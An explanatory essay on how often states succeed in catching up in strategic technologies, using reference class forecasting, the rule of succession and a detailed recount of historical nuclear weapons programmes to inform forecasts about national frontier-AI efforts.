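# How often states catch up in strategic technologies, and what that suggests for frontier AI

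## How success rates for catch-up programmes are counted

Governments regularly announce that they will reach the frontier of a technology where another country leads. They have done this for nuclear weapons, advanced chips, airliners, supercomputers and space rockets, and some now do it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. How likely are they to succeed? Such an effort counts as a catch-up programme if it has a top-level government decision and dedicated money behind it, and aims at a technology that another country already has or leads in.

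A finance ministry needs to know how often catch-up programmes succeed before it pays for a national AI model, because the project's sponsors will mostly give reasons why it should work. A negotiator also needs the success rate to judge how much a state gives up by agreeing to stay out of a technology. That concession is worth the value of having the technology multiplied by the chance that the state would have succeeded. If the chance is one in ten, the concession is worth much less than the state suggests in its speeches.

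Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the share of past cases that had a given outcome. The past cases form a reference class, the set that a forecaster judges similar enough to the new case to use in predicting it. The base rate depends heavily on choices that someone has to make before counting.

### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished case data about the particular case, such as a new novel's plot and author, from base-rate data about how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. People rely on case data even when these are thin, which makes their plans worse. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be high. A programme with ten independent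 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, completes all ten only about 35% of the time.

Kahneman gives the standard illustration in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In Israel in the 1970s, he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. The members privately guessed that they would finish a draft in about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years or more than ten. The team carried on, and the book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on comparable teams a fluke, and rests his case on the general argument that a well-chosen reference class at least shows roughly where the answer lies.

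A forecast can still depart from the class average. Kahneman and Tversky suggested placing it between that average and an estimate based on the details of the case, and closer to the average the worse such estimates have predicted past outcomes. Suppose 30% of similar programmes succeeded and an expert panel gives the new one an 80% chance. The forecast stays at 30% if past panels had no predictive value, and moves to 40% if their record justifies giving the panel's estimate a weight of one fifth. Kahneman and Tversky noted that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

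Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. Britain's finance ministry had already told appraisers in 2003 to correct for optimism with data from past projects, and in 2004 the transport ministry adopted figures that Flyvbjerg had helped to produce. Of 172 finished road projects, 80% had overrun their budgets by 32% or less, so a promoter who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget had to add 32%. For rail, the addition was 57%. The method was first recorded in use on a planned Edinburgh tram line. The promoter had estimated the cost at about £320 million, including a 25% allowance. Outside reviewers used the rail figure instead of that allowance and got £400 million.

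Flyvbjerg's figures measure cost overruns, whereas a government chasing a rival's technology also has to ask whether it will succeed at all. Part of his diagnosis still applies. He blames bad forecasts both on honest optimism and on promoters who skew their numbers to win funding, which is a reason for the ministry not to let a programme's sponsors do the count. He expects reference-class forecasting to help most with projects that are new to the people running them but use well-known technology, and he warns that a class is harder to choose when the technology itself is unfamiliar. A latecomer's first satellite launch fits the favourable case quite well, but an attempt to match next year's best AI model doesn't, because the technology is unfamiliar.

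### The reference class problem

A middle-sized country's programme to develop its own large jet engine belongs to several classes at once, including jet engine programmes, state-funded industrial projects of any kind, efforts by countries that already make aircraft parts, and efforts under export controls. Each class has its own success rate, and there is no way to calculate which class is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it arise for all the main interpretations of probability, including probability as a degree of belief, although many philosophers treat it as a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency.

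The size of a reference class also complicates the choice. Kahneman and Tversky used the example of a forthcoming book. The class of all hardcover novels gives a reliable average, but the books in it have little in common. The same author's earlier books are a more natural comparison, but there are few of them and the new book may fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might serve best. For catch-up programmes, it is probably sensible to calculate the rate in several classes, show the spread, and argue openly about which class the new case resembles. For frontier AI, the estimate depends mostly on that last judgement.

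### What counts as a start and as a success

The success rate for catch-up programmes depends on what counts as starting one. A loose rule counts a minister's speech that commits no money, or a physics institute that studies reactors but may never have had orders to build a bomb. A strict rule requires a top-level decision and dedicated funding. Suppose twenty states looked into a technology, ten of them met the strict rule, and six of those ten succeeded. The success rate is 30% under the loose rule and 60% under the strict one. Counts of nuclear weapons programmes differ partly because they use different rules.

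The strict rule suits the finance ministry, which is asked for money at about the point when a programme starts to count. But governments hide decisions and budgets, and successful programmes usually leave more evidence that they were approved, so the rule may miss more failures than successes.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Kahneman's team finished its textbook, but by then the education ministry had lost interest and nobody ever used it. The project counts as a success if the test is whether the team delivered a book, but as a failure if the test is whether pupils learned from it. For technologies, the equivalent choice is between threshold success and frontier success. A state achieves threshold success when it performs the function at least once with a system it developed itself. Putting one satellite in orbit on its own rocket counts, but buying a launch abroad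 does not. A state achieves frontier success when it, or a firm it backed, catches up with the leader and stays level for several years.

The right definition depends on the goal. A first nuclear explosion or satellite launch is a fixed threshold, which stays the same after someone reaches it. The most advanced chip process is a moving frontier, which the leaders keep advancing. A latecomer can reach a fixed threshold slowly, but to catch up on a moving frontier it has to advance faster than the leader for long enough to close the gap.

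Suppose a country starts four chip generations behind and masters a new generation every 18 months. If the leader stood still, the country would catch up in six years. If the leader brings out a new generation every two years, the gap shrinks by only one sixth of a generation a year and takes 24 years to close. The programme then needs funding for four times as long, even though it advances faster than the leader throughout.

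Even a state that catches up may fall behind again. In *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership*, Mazarr (2026) writes that a clear threshold for success in the rivalry between the United States and China "remains elusive" because science and technology keep advancing. He also observes that China gained ground in products such as solar cells and batteries, where the underlying technology is decades old and widely available, so a skilled second mover could win on manufacturing. Catching up with a frontier that has slowed is more like reaching a fixed threshold, so success rates from such fields will overstate a latecomer's chances in a fast-moving one.

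### Programmes that stopped and programmes still running

Many catch-up programmes end without either a working system or a clear technical failure. Five outcome codes keep the different endings apart.

| Outcome code | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | The state meets the chosen definition of success, even if it later gives the technology up | South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them |
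| Stopped by choice | The government ends an effort that it could have continued | Sweden's nuclear weapons effort |
| Failed | The system does not work, or it works and fails commercially | An airliner that flies but wins almost no orders |
| Ended by others' action | War, inspection or denial puts an end to the effort | Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Open | The effort continues and has not yet succeeded | A three-year-old rocket programme with no launch so far |

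Denial here means leading states withholding inputs or knowledge, for instance through export controls. Some cases could fit more than one code. For example, a firm that cannot buy the machines it needs and makes bad chips with the ones it has could be coded as "failed" or as "ended by others' action".

The finance ministry and the negotiator introduced at the outset need different denominators. Imagine ten finished programmes: four reached their goal, three were stopped voluntarily by their governments, two failed and one was ended by a foreign power. The finance ministry should use four out of ten, or 40%, because the money is gone whether a programme failed or the government chose to stop it. The negotiator wants to know what the state could do if it persisted, so can exclude the three voluntary stops and use four out of seven, or 57%. That second figure is probably too high, because governments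 are more likely to stop programmes that are going badly, so some of the three would have failed anyway.

Open cases belong in a separate list that gives their ages, not in the total of finished cases. If the successes in a field took seven to ten years, as with the curriculum teams, a programme's lack of success by its third year is not evidence that it has failed. Leaving open cases out can still bias the success rate. If programmes fail quickly but succeed slowly, the finished cases in a young field will make the rate look too low. The rate will look too high if ministers keep hopeless projects alive to avoid embarrassment. Counting every open case first as a failure and then as a success shows how much these cases could change the rate. Adding three open programmes to the ten above gives a range from 4 in 13 to 7 in 13, or 31% to 54%.

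### Missing failures and small samples

Counts of catch-up programmes often miss failures. Histories record the countries that exploded a bomb or launched a satellite, and they record spectacular fiascos, but an effort that lost its budget after four years may survive only in an archive. Suppose twenty programmes started and eight succeeded. A historian who finds all eight successes but only half of the twelve failures will report a success rate of 57%, when the true rate is 40%. This is survivorship bias, and it affects experts too. The curriculum expert on Kahneman's team knew the other teams well, but he had never noticed how many gave up until someone asked him directly. The best protection is to list programmes from evidence that they started, such as decrees, budget lines and the founding of agencies, and follow each one forward, because a list that begins with the countries that have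 the technology today will miss most of the failures.

Even a complete list will be short, since few states ever attempt any one of these technologies. Raw percentages then mislead. If four states have tried something and none has succeeded, the observed rate is zero, but nobody should conclude that a fifth attempt is hopeless. The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, deals with this. For s successes in n finished cases, it estimates the chance that the next case succeeds as

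(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula comes from treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updating on the record. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. No successes in four tries gives 1/6, about 17%. Three successes in eight gives 4/10, or 40%, against a raw rate of 37.5%. As the number of tries grows, the two imaginary cases have less effect.

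A small sample also leaves a wide range of true rates plausible, because very different rates can produce the same short record. With a true success rate of 40%, four programmes in a row would still fail about 13% of the time. On Laplace's assumption, three successes in eight cases give a 90% interval of 17% to 66% for the true rate. Thirty in eighty would narrow that to between 29% and 47%, but no strategic technology has close to eighty finished programmes. Coding choices also matter more in a small sample. If a second coder moves one of the eight cases from failure to success, the estimate rises from 40% to 50%.

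The formula understates the uncertainty because it treats the cases as independent. States buy from the same suppliers, copy each other's designs and face the same export controls, so eight programmes may provide only as much information as four or five independent ones.

### An existing count: government control of innovations

An exploratory study posted on an online discussion forum applied this kind of counting to the related question of whether the US government will control the first artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that matches people across most kinds of task. The study covered 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023 and defined control as the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The US government controlled 7.7 of the innovations by that definition, or 28%. The counts are fractional because some innovations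 had several developers. The rate was 35% for innovations from the world wars and the Cold War and 19% for the rest. It was 38% for projects that cost the equivalent of a billion dollars or more and 24% for cheaper ones.

A commenter objected that the coding of "control" was loose. The study gave the aeroplane a zero because the Wright brothers were private inventors, though companies such as Boeing and Lockheed later built aircraft for the government in huge numbers. It also gave a zero to the decoding of the human genome, which the US government initiated, largely funded and directed. The author replied that the labels, mostly borrowed from another researcher's dataset, were imperfect but reasonable on average. The commenter was not persuaded and argued that by the same logic AI could never count as government-controlled, since the inventors of neural networks worked with little government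 involvement.

The objection has force, because counting the aeroplane and the genome as one full case each lifts the rate from 28% to about 35%. The comparison by cost is weaker still. It rests on three controlled projects out of eight, the same record as in the example above, and the 24% for cheaper projects is well within the interval of 17% to 66%. The study did stress that its samples were small and its figures exploratory.

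*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a forecasting workshop, addresses nearly the same question but uses a stricter definition. It counts a project as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop developing the system and acquires the finished product. The organisers sorted 35 past US innovations into five classes. The government-led share was 23% for earlier AI developments, 40% for general-purpose technologies, 57% for dual-use technologies, 63% for ambitious scientific and engineering projects and 78% for megaprojects. With the classes weighted equally, their statistical tool gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. The eleven participants saw these figures but still forecast 34% on average, close to their initial average.

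The workshop's success rates are higher than the forum study's, even though its definition is stricter. The forum study reports 28% across three categories for which the workshop's rates are 40%, 57% and 63%. Part of the reason is that the two included different innovations. The workshop's organisers dropped those that were not purely American, including nanotechnology and the Human Genome Project, while the forum study kept both.

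Neither dataset gives a government's chance of success, because both list only completed innovations and leave out failed attempts. Their figures show who was in charge when a technology arrived. Calculating a success rate requires a list of attempts, and scholars have come closest to compiling one for nuclear weapons.

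## How many nuclear weapons programmes succeeded

Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Scholars largely agree on this list. *Proliferation, Nuclear*, an encyclopedia entry by Wellerstein, names the same ten, eight of which had tested a device by 2006. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it, and Israel has never openly tested. Scholars disagree about how many other states tried, and when each attempt began and ended. The success rate is 32% if 31 states tried and 63% if 16 did.

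### States that explored and states that launched programmes

Both of those totals come from one dataset, published in Bleek (2017), *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* Bleek found that 31 states at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and that ten of them, or 32%, acquired deliverable weapons. Sources disagree on how many launched a programme. The summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, which published the paper, gives seventeen, but the summary from the centre that co-published it gives sixteen. Gudbergsdottir, who wrote about the paper for Bleek's own institute and took the figures from its introduction, also gives sixteen. Sixteen is therefore probably right, but the choice matters little, since ten out of sixteen is 63% and ten out of seventeen is 59%.

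The choice between counting every state that explored nuclear weapons and counting only those that launched a programme matters much more. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's data, classes a state as "considering" weapons if its leaders explore whether to acquire them, or increase the country's nuclear capabilities, without launching a dedicated programme. A state is "pursuing" them if it has an active programme to acquire weapons or the ability to build them at short notice. It possesses them once it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver, even if it has not tested one.

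If a forecaster knows only that a government is exploring nuclear weapons, a reasonable starting estimate of its chance of success is about 32%. For a finance ministry deciding whether to approve a programme, the starting estimate is about 60%, because this rate excludes the roughly half of exploring states that never started one. Even the second rate may slightly understate success, since a state that wanted only the ability to build a bomb quickly, and got it, would appear in this data as a programme that never produced a weapon.

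### Seventeen dedicated projects

Overall rates also hide a change over time. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Hymans listed seventeen projects that followed a decision to pursue the bomb, and left out states that merely hedged. His selection rule is close to the strict rule for a catch-up programme. He timed each project from the decision to the first successful test, to the first operational weapon if there was no test, or to the point where the state gave up.

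All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded. The United States took three years, the Soviet Union four, Britain and France six each, China nine, India ten and Israel fifteen. The average was 7.6 years, though Hymans gives it as about seven. Ten projects have begun since 1970, and only three succeeded: South Africa's in five years, Pakistan's in 18 and North Korea's in 29, an average of about 17. Six states gave up after six to 33 years. Iran had been trying for 26 years when Hymans compiled the list, and should be counted as unresolved.

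Many experts expected nuclear weapons to be easier to build than they have proved to be. Hymans quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs. He also quotes two veterans of the American weapons programme, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised society with enough money and determination could build one in less than three years. No state on the list has done it that quickly. The fastest after the United States was the Soviet Union, which took four years.

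Hymans started from an older dataset and changed it in four places. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, had divided the path to the bomb into three stages, and Hymans took the states that they coded as having reached the middle stage, "pursuit". He then made these changes:

- He removed Argentina, which Singh and Way had as pursuing weapons from 1978 to 1990, because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project.
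- He promoted Yugoslavia from exploration to pursuit, because President Tito directly ordered a weapons project in 1974.
- He added Syria, whose suspected project came to light only in 2007, though he noted doubts about its purpose, its starting date and whether an Israeli air strike really ended it.
- He dated North Korea's success to its test in 2009, because he regarded the 2006 test as a failure.

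Undoing the changes barely affects the result. Hymans's list has three successes in nine finished projects since 1970. Removing Yugoslavia and Syria and adding Argentina makes it three in eight.

### The rates for a latecomer

The base rate for catch-up programmes should exclude the United States, which built the first bomb. That leaves six successes out of six before 1970 and three out of nine since, or nine out of fifteen (60%) overall. Counting Iran as a failure lowers the rate to 56%, and counting it as a success raises it to 63%.

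The record since 1970 is the more natural comparison for a state that starts now, because the states in it faced more similar conditions. Three of the nine programmes succeeded, a raw rate of 33%, which the rule of succession adjusts to 4/11, or 36%. On Laplace's assumption, the 90% interval for the true rate runs from 15% to 61%. The standard "exact" 95% interval, which doesn't need that assumption, is wider, at 7% to 70%. The data are therefore consistent with a success rate as low as one in seven or as high as more than half. Iran's eventual outcome would shift the raw rate to 30% or 40%, a small change compared with the width of either interval.

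A count of finished projects also leaves out how long each one lasted. A state that gave up after six years had less opportunity to succeed than one that persisted for 33. Dividing successes by the total years that programmes ran accounts for this, and it also includes Iran, which contributes 26 years and no success. The seven early projects ran for a total of 53 years, a rate of 13 successes per hundred programme-years (12 without the United States). The ten later projects ran for 159 years, a rate of about two per hundred.

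If the yearly chance of success were constant, a programme at the early rate would have a 76% chance of producing a bomb within ten years and a 94% chance within twenty. At the later rate, the chances are 17% and 32%. These figures probably overstate the chances of very young programmes, because no programme has enough uranium or plutonium for a weapon in its first few years. Of the ten programmes since 1970, only South Africa's had produced a weapon by its tenth year, so a ministry that reviewed its programme after paying for ten years would usually have found no weapon.

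### Whether the break around 1970 could be chance

With so few cases, a striking pattern can arise by luck. Sixteen of Hymans's projects have finished, and six of those failed. All six failures were among the nine that began after 1970. If a project's start date had no bearing on its outcome, the chance of this would be about 1%, because only 84 of the 8,008 ways to distribute six failures among sixteen projects put them all in the later group.

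That figure overstates the evidence, because Hymans chose 1970 as the dividing line after the outcomes were known. The line falls exactly where the run of successes ends. The last early success began in 1964, and the first two failures, Libya and South Korea, began in 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, which is an independent reason to choose that year. But a dividing line at 1975 would give nine successes in twelve programmes before it and one in four after it, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time.

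Comparing projects two at a time avoids having to choose a cutoff year. The ten successes and six failures make sixty pairs of one success and one failure. In 51 of those pairs the successful project began first, in eight the failed one did, and in one both began in the same year. If start dates didn't matter, a result this lopsided in favour of early starters would turn up about 1% of the time. So on Hymans's list the decline doesn't depend on the choice of 1970. The 1% figure is calculated as if the projects were independent, which they weren't. Britain, for instance, joined the American wartime project before it built its own bomb, so the two countries' successes aren't fully separate.

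The evidence that the successful projects became slower is weaker, because it rests on only three late successes. One reviewer of Hymans's book noted in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) that one of these, South Africa, was the only late starter to succeed relatively quickly. If the ten durations were shuffled at random, the average for the three late projects would be at least as long as the observed average about 7% of the time.

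### Disputes over the coding

All of these tests take the list of projects as given. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, argued that statistical studies of nuclear proliferation share five serious problems. The first is that the start and end dates of programmes are ambiguous, yet researchers seldom check whether their findings hold under other codings. They also complained that researchers often choose datasets for convenience, and used the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan to show the danger of relying on ready-made ones. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, also warns that because so few states have succeeded, recoding a handful of events can change the substance of a finding. Doubtful codings also carry over into later work when datasets are reused. PNNL, a US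 government laboratory, validated its own model of proliferation against a merger of existing datasets.

Hymans accepts that all such lists are "quite unreliable", but maintains that other lists of dedicated projects show the same basic trends. In a later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he went further and claimed that there is a rough consensus on seventeen projects and that the patterns hold when the projects are coded differently. This can be checked against a rival list.

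The rival list, from Jo and Gartzke's *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006), contains 21 states with weapons programmes. Twelve of the programmes began before 1970. Seven of these are Hymans's early successes, and the other five are those of Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan, none of which got a bomb. The early success rate is therefore 58% on this list, compared with 100% on Hymans's. The rate since 1970 is three in eight, or 38%, if North Korea counts as a success and Iran is left out as undecided. A gap the size of the one between 58% and 38% would arise by chance about a third of the time.

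The two lists disagree about dates too, sometimes widely:

| State | Hymans | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1946 to 1952 | 1941 to 1952 |
| Israel | 1958 to 1973 | 1955 to 1966 |
| India | 1964 to 1974 | 1964 to 1965, then 1972 to 1988 |
| Pakistan | 1972 to 1990 | 1972 to 1987 |
| South Africa | 1974 to 1979 | 1971 to 1979 |
| Iraq | 1982 to 1991 | 1973 to 2002 |

India is the most consequential of these. Hymans treats its work as a single project that ended with the explosion of 1974, and notes that India was officially seeking a "peaceful nuclear explosive". Jo and Gartzke record that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi revoked the first project in 1966 and authorised another in 1972. They also say India possessed weapons from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. If Hymans had split India's work in the same way, he would have counted an early project that stopped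 and a late one that succeeded. The early success rate would then be six in seven and the later one four in ten, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance would rise from 1% to 8%.

Whether the five extra early failures belong in the count depends on how strong the evidence must be that a programme started. For declared nuclear states, Jo and Gartzke apply a strict rule and date the start from when the highest decision-maker authorised a programme. For other states, they use the year in which nuclear activity noticeably increased. Their evidence for Germany is a patent issued by an army research office, for Sweden the efforts of a defence research institute, and for Taiwan a proposal from the defence ministry. None of these is a funded, top-level decision. The evidence for Japan and Yugoslavia is stronger. Japan's war minister ordered the army's air force research institute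 to speed up its work in 1943, and an official Yugoslav document of 1953 named atomic weapons as one of two goals of the nuclear programme. Adding only those two to Hymans's list makes the early record seven successes in nine programmes.

Strict lists may also overstate the success rate in the early period. Hymans thinks that Singh and Way classed Yugoslavia's 1974 project as mere exploration because "it never amounted to anything". If coders tend to do this, they leave programmes off the list because they failed, which inflates the success rate. Hymans corrected the entry for 1974, but he left Yugoslavia's earlier effort, from the 1950s and 1960s, classed as exploration.

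Excluding every country that started during the war, by Jo and Gartzke's dates, barely changes their early success rate. One could exclude only Germany and Japan, because no country had a bomb in 1943 for them to catch up with, but the same reasoning would exclude Britain and the Soviet Union, which also started during the war. Of the seven countries left, France, China, Israel and India succeeded and Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan did not, a success rate of 57%.

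The next table compares the codings. It counts only finished projects, treating North Korea's as a success and Iran's as still open. The last column gives the probability that early projects would lead by at least that much if start dates made no difference.

| Coding | Begun before 1970 | Begun since 1970 | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hymans | 7 of 7 | 3 of 9 (33%) | 1% |
| The same, without the United States | 6 of 6 | 3 of 9 (33%) | 2% |
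| Singh and Way, without Hymans's changes | 7 of 7 | 3 of 8 (38%) | 2% |
| Hymans, with India's work split in two | 6 of 7 (86%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8% |
| Hymans, with Japan and Yugoslavia's first effort added | 7 of 9 (78%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 8% |
| Jo and Gartzke | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 32% |

The success rate for later programmes stays between 33% and 40% under every coding, which supports using it as a base rate for a new nuclear programme. However, the codings share most of their cases, so combining them can't narrow the interval much. The rate for early programmes is far less certain. It ranges from 58% to 100%, and reaches 100% only under the strict lists. Early programmes probably succeeded more often than later ones, but nobody can measure the difference well.

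The slowdown holds up somewhat better than the perfect early record. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, with India's work split into two programmes, the six early successes took 7.5 years on average and the four later ones took 16.5, if North Korea's ended in 2009. Successes per hundred programme-years fall from about six to about two. They also fall on Hymans's list, but by a factor of seven rather than less than three.

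Wider lists lower the success rate. Jo and Gartzke summarise one by Ariel Levite that includes Austria, Canada, Egypt, Indonesia, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland among the states that tried and gave up, and Algeria and Libya among those still trying in 2002. Adding these ten to Jo and Gartzke's 21 gives 31 states, the same number as Bleek's explorers, and brings the success rate back down to about 32%. Few of the ten would pass a test that requires a decision by the country's leaders and a dedicated budget. Jo and Gartzke left Egypt out, for example, because it never obtained the large reactors it would have needed to make plutonium.

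### The projects by outcome

Hymans's list is the best starting point for comparison with other technologies, because its rule for what counts as a start is closest to the definition of a catch-up programme. He records all six failures as abandoned, but they ended in different ways, which the outcome codes distinguish. Libya, South Korea and Brazil ended efforts that they could have continued, at least for a time. Yugoslavia's project made too little progress for anyone to need to stop it. War and inspections ended Iraq's project, and an air strike apparently ended Syria's.

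With the projects coded this way, the finance ministry's success rate for those begun since 1970 is still three in nine. The negotiator, who leaves out the voluntary stops, gets three in six, or 50%. Some of the codes are debatable. Iraq's project had serious technical problems before the war and could count as failed, but that would change neither rate. Recoding Libya as a technical failure would lower the negotiator's rate to three in seven, or 43%.

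| State | Start | Outcome | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (first mover) | 1942 | Reached | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Reached | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | Reached | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Reached | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Reached | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Reached | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Reached | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Stopped by choice | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Stopped by choice | 8 |
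| Pakistan | 1972 | Reached | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Reached | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Failed | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Stopped by choice | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Reached | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Ended by others' action | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Open | 26 by 2011 |
| Syria | 2001 | Ended by others' action | 6 |

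## Why nuclear weapons programmes stopped or failed

Six governments on Hymans's list had projects that ended without a weapon. Some could probably have built one if they had continued, while others had made little progress after a decade or more. A forecaster estimating what a determined state can achieve has to distinguish between these two groups, which is harder than the outcome codes make it look.

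### The six unsuccessful projects

Libya's project is coded "stopped by choice" because Muammar Qaddafi gave it up in 2003 when he could have continued. However, the project had made little progress. Libya had bought a complete kit for a uranium enrichment plant from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and Hymans notes that international inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. A project is easier to give up when it is making little progress, so this case involves both choice and inability.

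South Korea also chose to stop, but under pressure in the 1970s from the United States, on which it depended for its defence. A coder who thinks South Korea had no real alternative could move the case to "ended by others' action". The negotiator's rate leaves out voluntary stops, so this change would add South Korea to the count and lower the rate for projects begun since 1970 from 50% to 43%.

Brazil's armed forces began secret nuclear work under military rule, and an elected president shut it down in 1990. The political scientist Vipin Narang doesn't count Brazil as having pursued a bomb. In an interview with MIT News, he places it among states that put some of the technology in place and went no further. If Brazil were removed from the list on that basis, the finance ministry's rate would rise from three in nine to three in eight.

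President Tito wanted a bomb, but Yugoslavia's project failed, mainly because it lacked skilled people. From the early 1950s many of the country's young scientists trained in Western laboratories, and thousands of scientists and engineers later left for good, including several members of Tito's original nuclear team. Some of those who stayed opposed the work, among them the physicist Ivan Supek, who became a prominent anti-nuclear campaigner.

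The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated in 1997 that Iraq could have made a first bomb from its own material in 1994 at the earliest if the 1991 war hadn't interrupted its project. Hymans thinks even that date is too early. If he is right, the project is better classed as "failed" than as "ended by others' action".

Israeli jets destroyed a North Korean-designed reactor in Syria in 2007. Narang says President Assad "came within weeks of the finish line", but he can only mean a working reactor, which is still a long way from a weapon. Syria is the clearest of the six cases in which outsiders ended an effort by force.

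### Capable states that held back

Sweden is on Jo and Gartzke's list but not on Hymans's. Its case shows that counting every state without a bomb as a failure can hide why the state doesn't have one. Switzer (2024), reviewing Narang's *Seeking The Bomb*, recounts that Sweden and Switzerland both faced the Soviet Union without belonging to NATO, and stayed interested in nuclear weapons until the late 1960s. They held back because they could not settle whether a bomb would deter an attack or make their position less stable, not because of technical trouble or foreign interference.

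Adding Sweden to the strict list of early latecomers gives six successes in seven programmes, or 86%. The finance ministry might accept that figure, but it is misleading for the negotiator, because Sweden's decision not to build a bomb doesn't show whether it could have built one. A count that includes enough states like Sweden mostly measures how many governments wanted a bomb. Bleek's 32% for states that at least explored the option has this problem, so it understates what a determined state can do.

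The negotiator's 50% leaves out Libya, South Korea and Brazil, some of which might have failed anyway. Suppose Libya would have failed, as the packing crates suggest, and South Korea and Brazil could each have succeeded or failed. Then between three and five of the nine projects begun since 1970 were capable of producing a bomb, or 33% to 56%. The finance ministry's 33% is the bottom of that range.

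### Leaders who override their scientists

Nuclear weapons projects since 1970 have failed more often and taken longer than earlier ones, even though most of the original scientific secrets are out and a black market sells much of the sensitive equipment. Hymans attributes this mainly to management. He argues that a project runs well when its scientists and engineers control their own work, so that expert reasoning settles technical questions. He bases this on histories of the American, Soviet, British and French projects, and finds that scientists and engineers had the same autonomy in Stalin's Soviet Union as in the three democracies.

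Whether leaders leave the experts alone depends on the state's institutions. Hymans takes two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a state with "legal-rational" institutions, rules and custom discourage politicians from interfering in technical work. In a "neopatrimonial" state, a strongman rules and officials expect him to interfere. Most early projects were in developed countries with legal-rational institutions, and most later ones were in developing countries without them. A strongman who badly wants a bomb also tends to meddle more, which slows the work down. Hymans treats India as an exception among developing countries, because it inherited a strong civil service from British rule and its scientists took the lead in the nuclear programme.

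China built a bomb even though it was poor and isolated in the 1950s and Mao Zedong distrusted experts and officials alike. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, put professional skill ahead of political loyalty and described himself as the servant of his experts. China tested a device in 1964, nine years after the project began and three years ahead of its target. Two years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent scientists off to do farm work and wrecked the country's nuclear submarine project. Hymans argues that with a merely competent manager, China would not have built a bomb before the Cultural Revolution and probably still would not have had one a decade later.

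According to *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013), a review of Hymans's book, Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly ten years without producing any highly enriched uranium, the material it needed for a weapon. Its scientists had responded eagerly when Saddam Hussein ordered a weapon after Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. But Saddam's cousin Hussein Kamel took over in May 1987 and abruptly replaced the enrichment method they had been working on. He tried to make up the lost time by buying from black-market suppliers, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny. He also intimidated the staff with unrealistic deadlines. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he ordered a crash effort to build a single bomb, which made almost no progress.

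Hymans argues that foreign help doesn't rescue a badly run project and can make it worse. Libya could buy equipment but couldn't use it. After the Second World War, Argentina's President Perón gave a laboratory on a remote island to Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications. Richter soon claimed to have achieved controlled nuclear fusion, but he had misread his experiment. By then Perón had alienated Argentina's own physicists, and the head of their association refused to work for him.

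Hymans considers two rival explanations, money and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and rejects both as the main cause. On money, he cites Iraq's billion dollars and a comparison of incomes. States that built the bomb had an average income of $3,773 per person when they started, in 1990 international dollars, against $5,520 for states that failed. This shows that a richer population doesn't guarantee success. It is weaker evidence about budgets, because China and India were poor per person but large enough to pay for a big project, while Libya was a small oil exporter with little industry. With so few countries, changing one can also shift the averages a good deal.

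Hymans argues that the treaty's enforcement can't have caused the slowdown, which had begun by the 1970s, because its inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s. Neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence knew of Iraq's huge project until the 1991 war. He also rejects American threats of preventive war as a cause, because they became more credible only after the Cold War.

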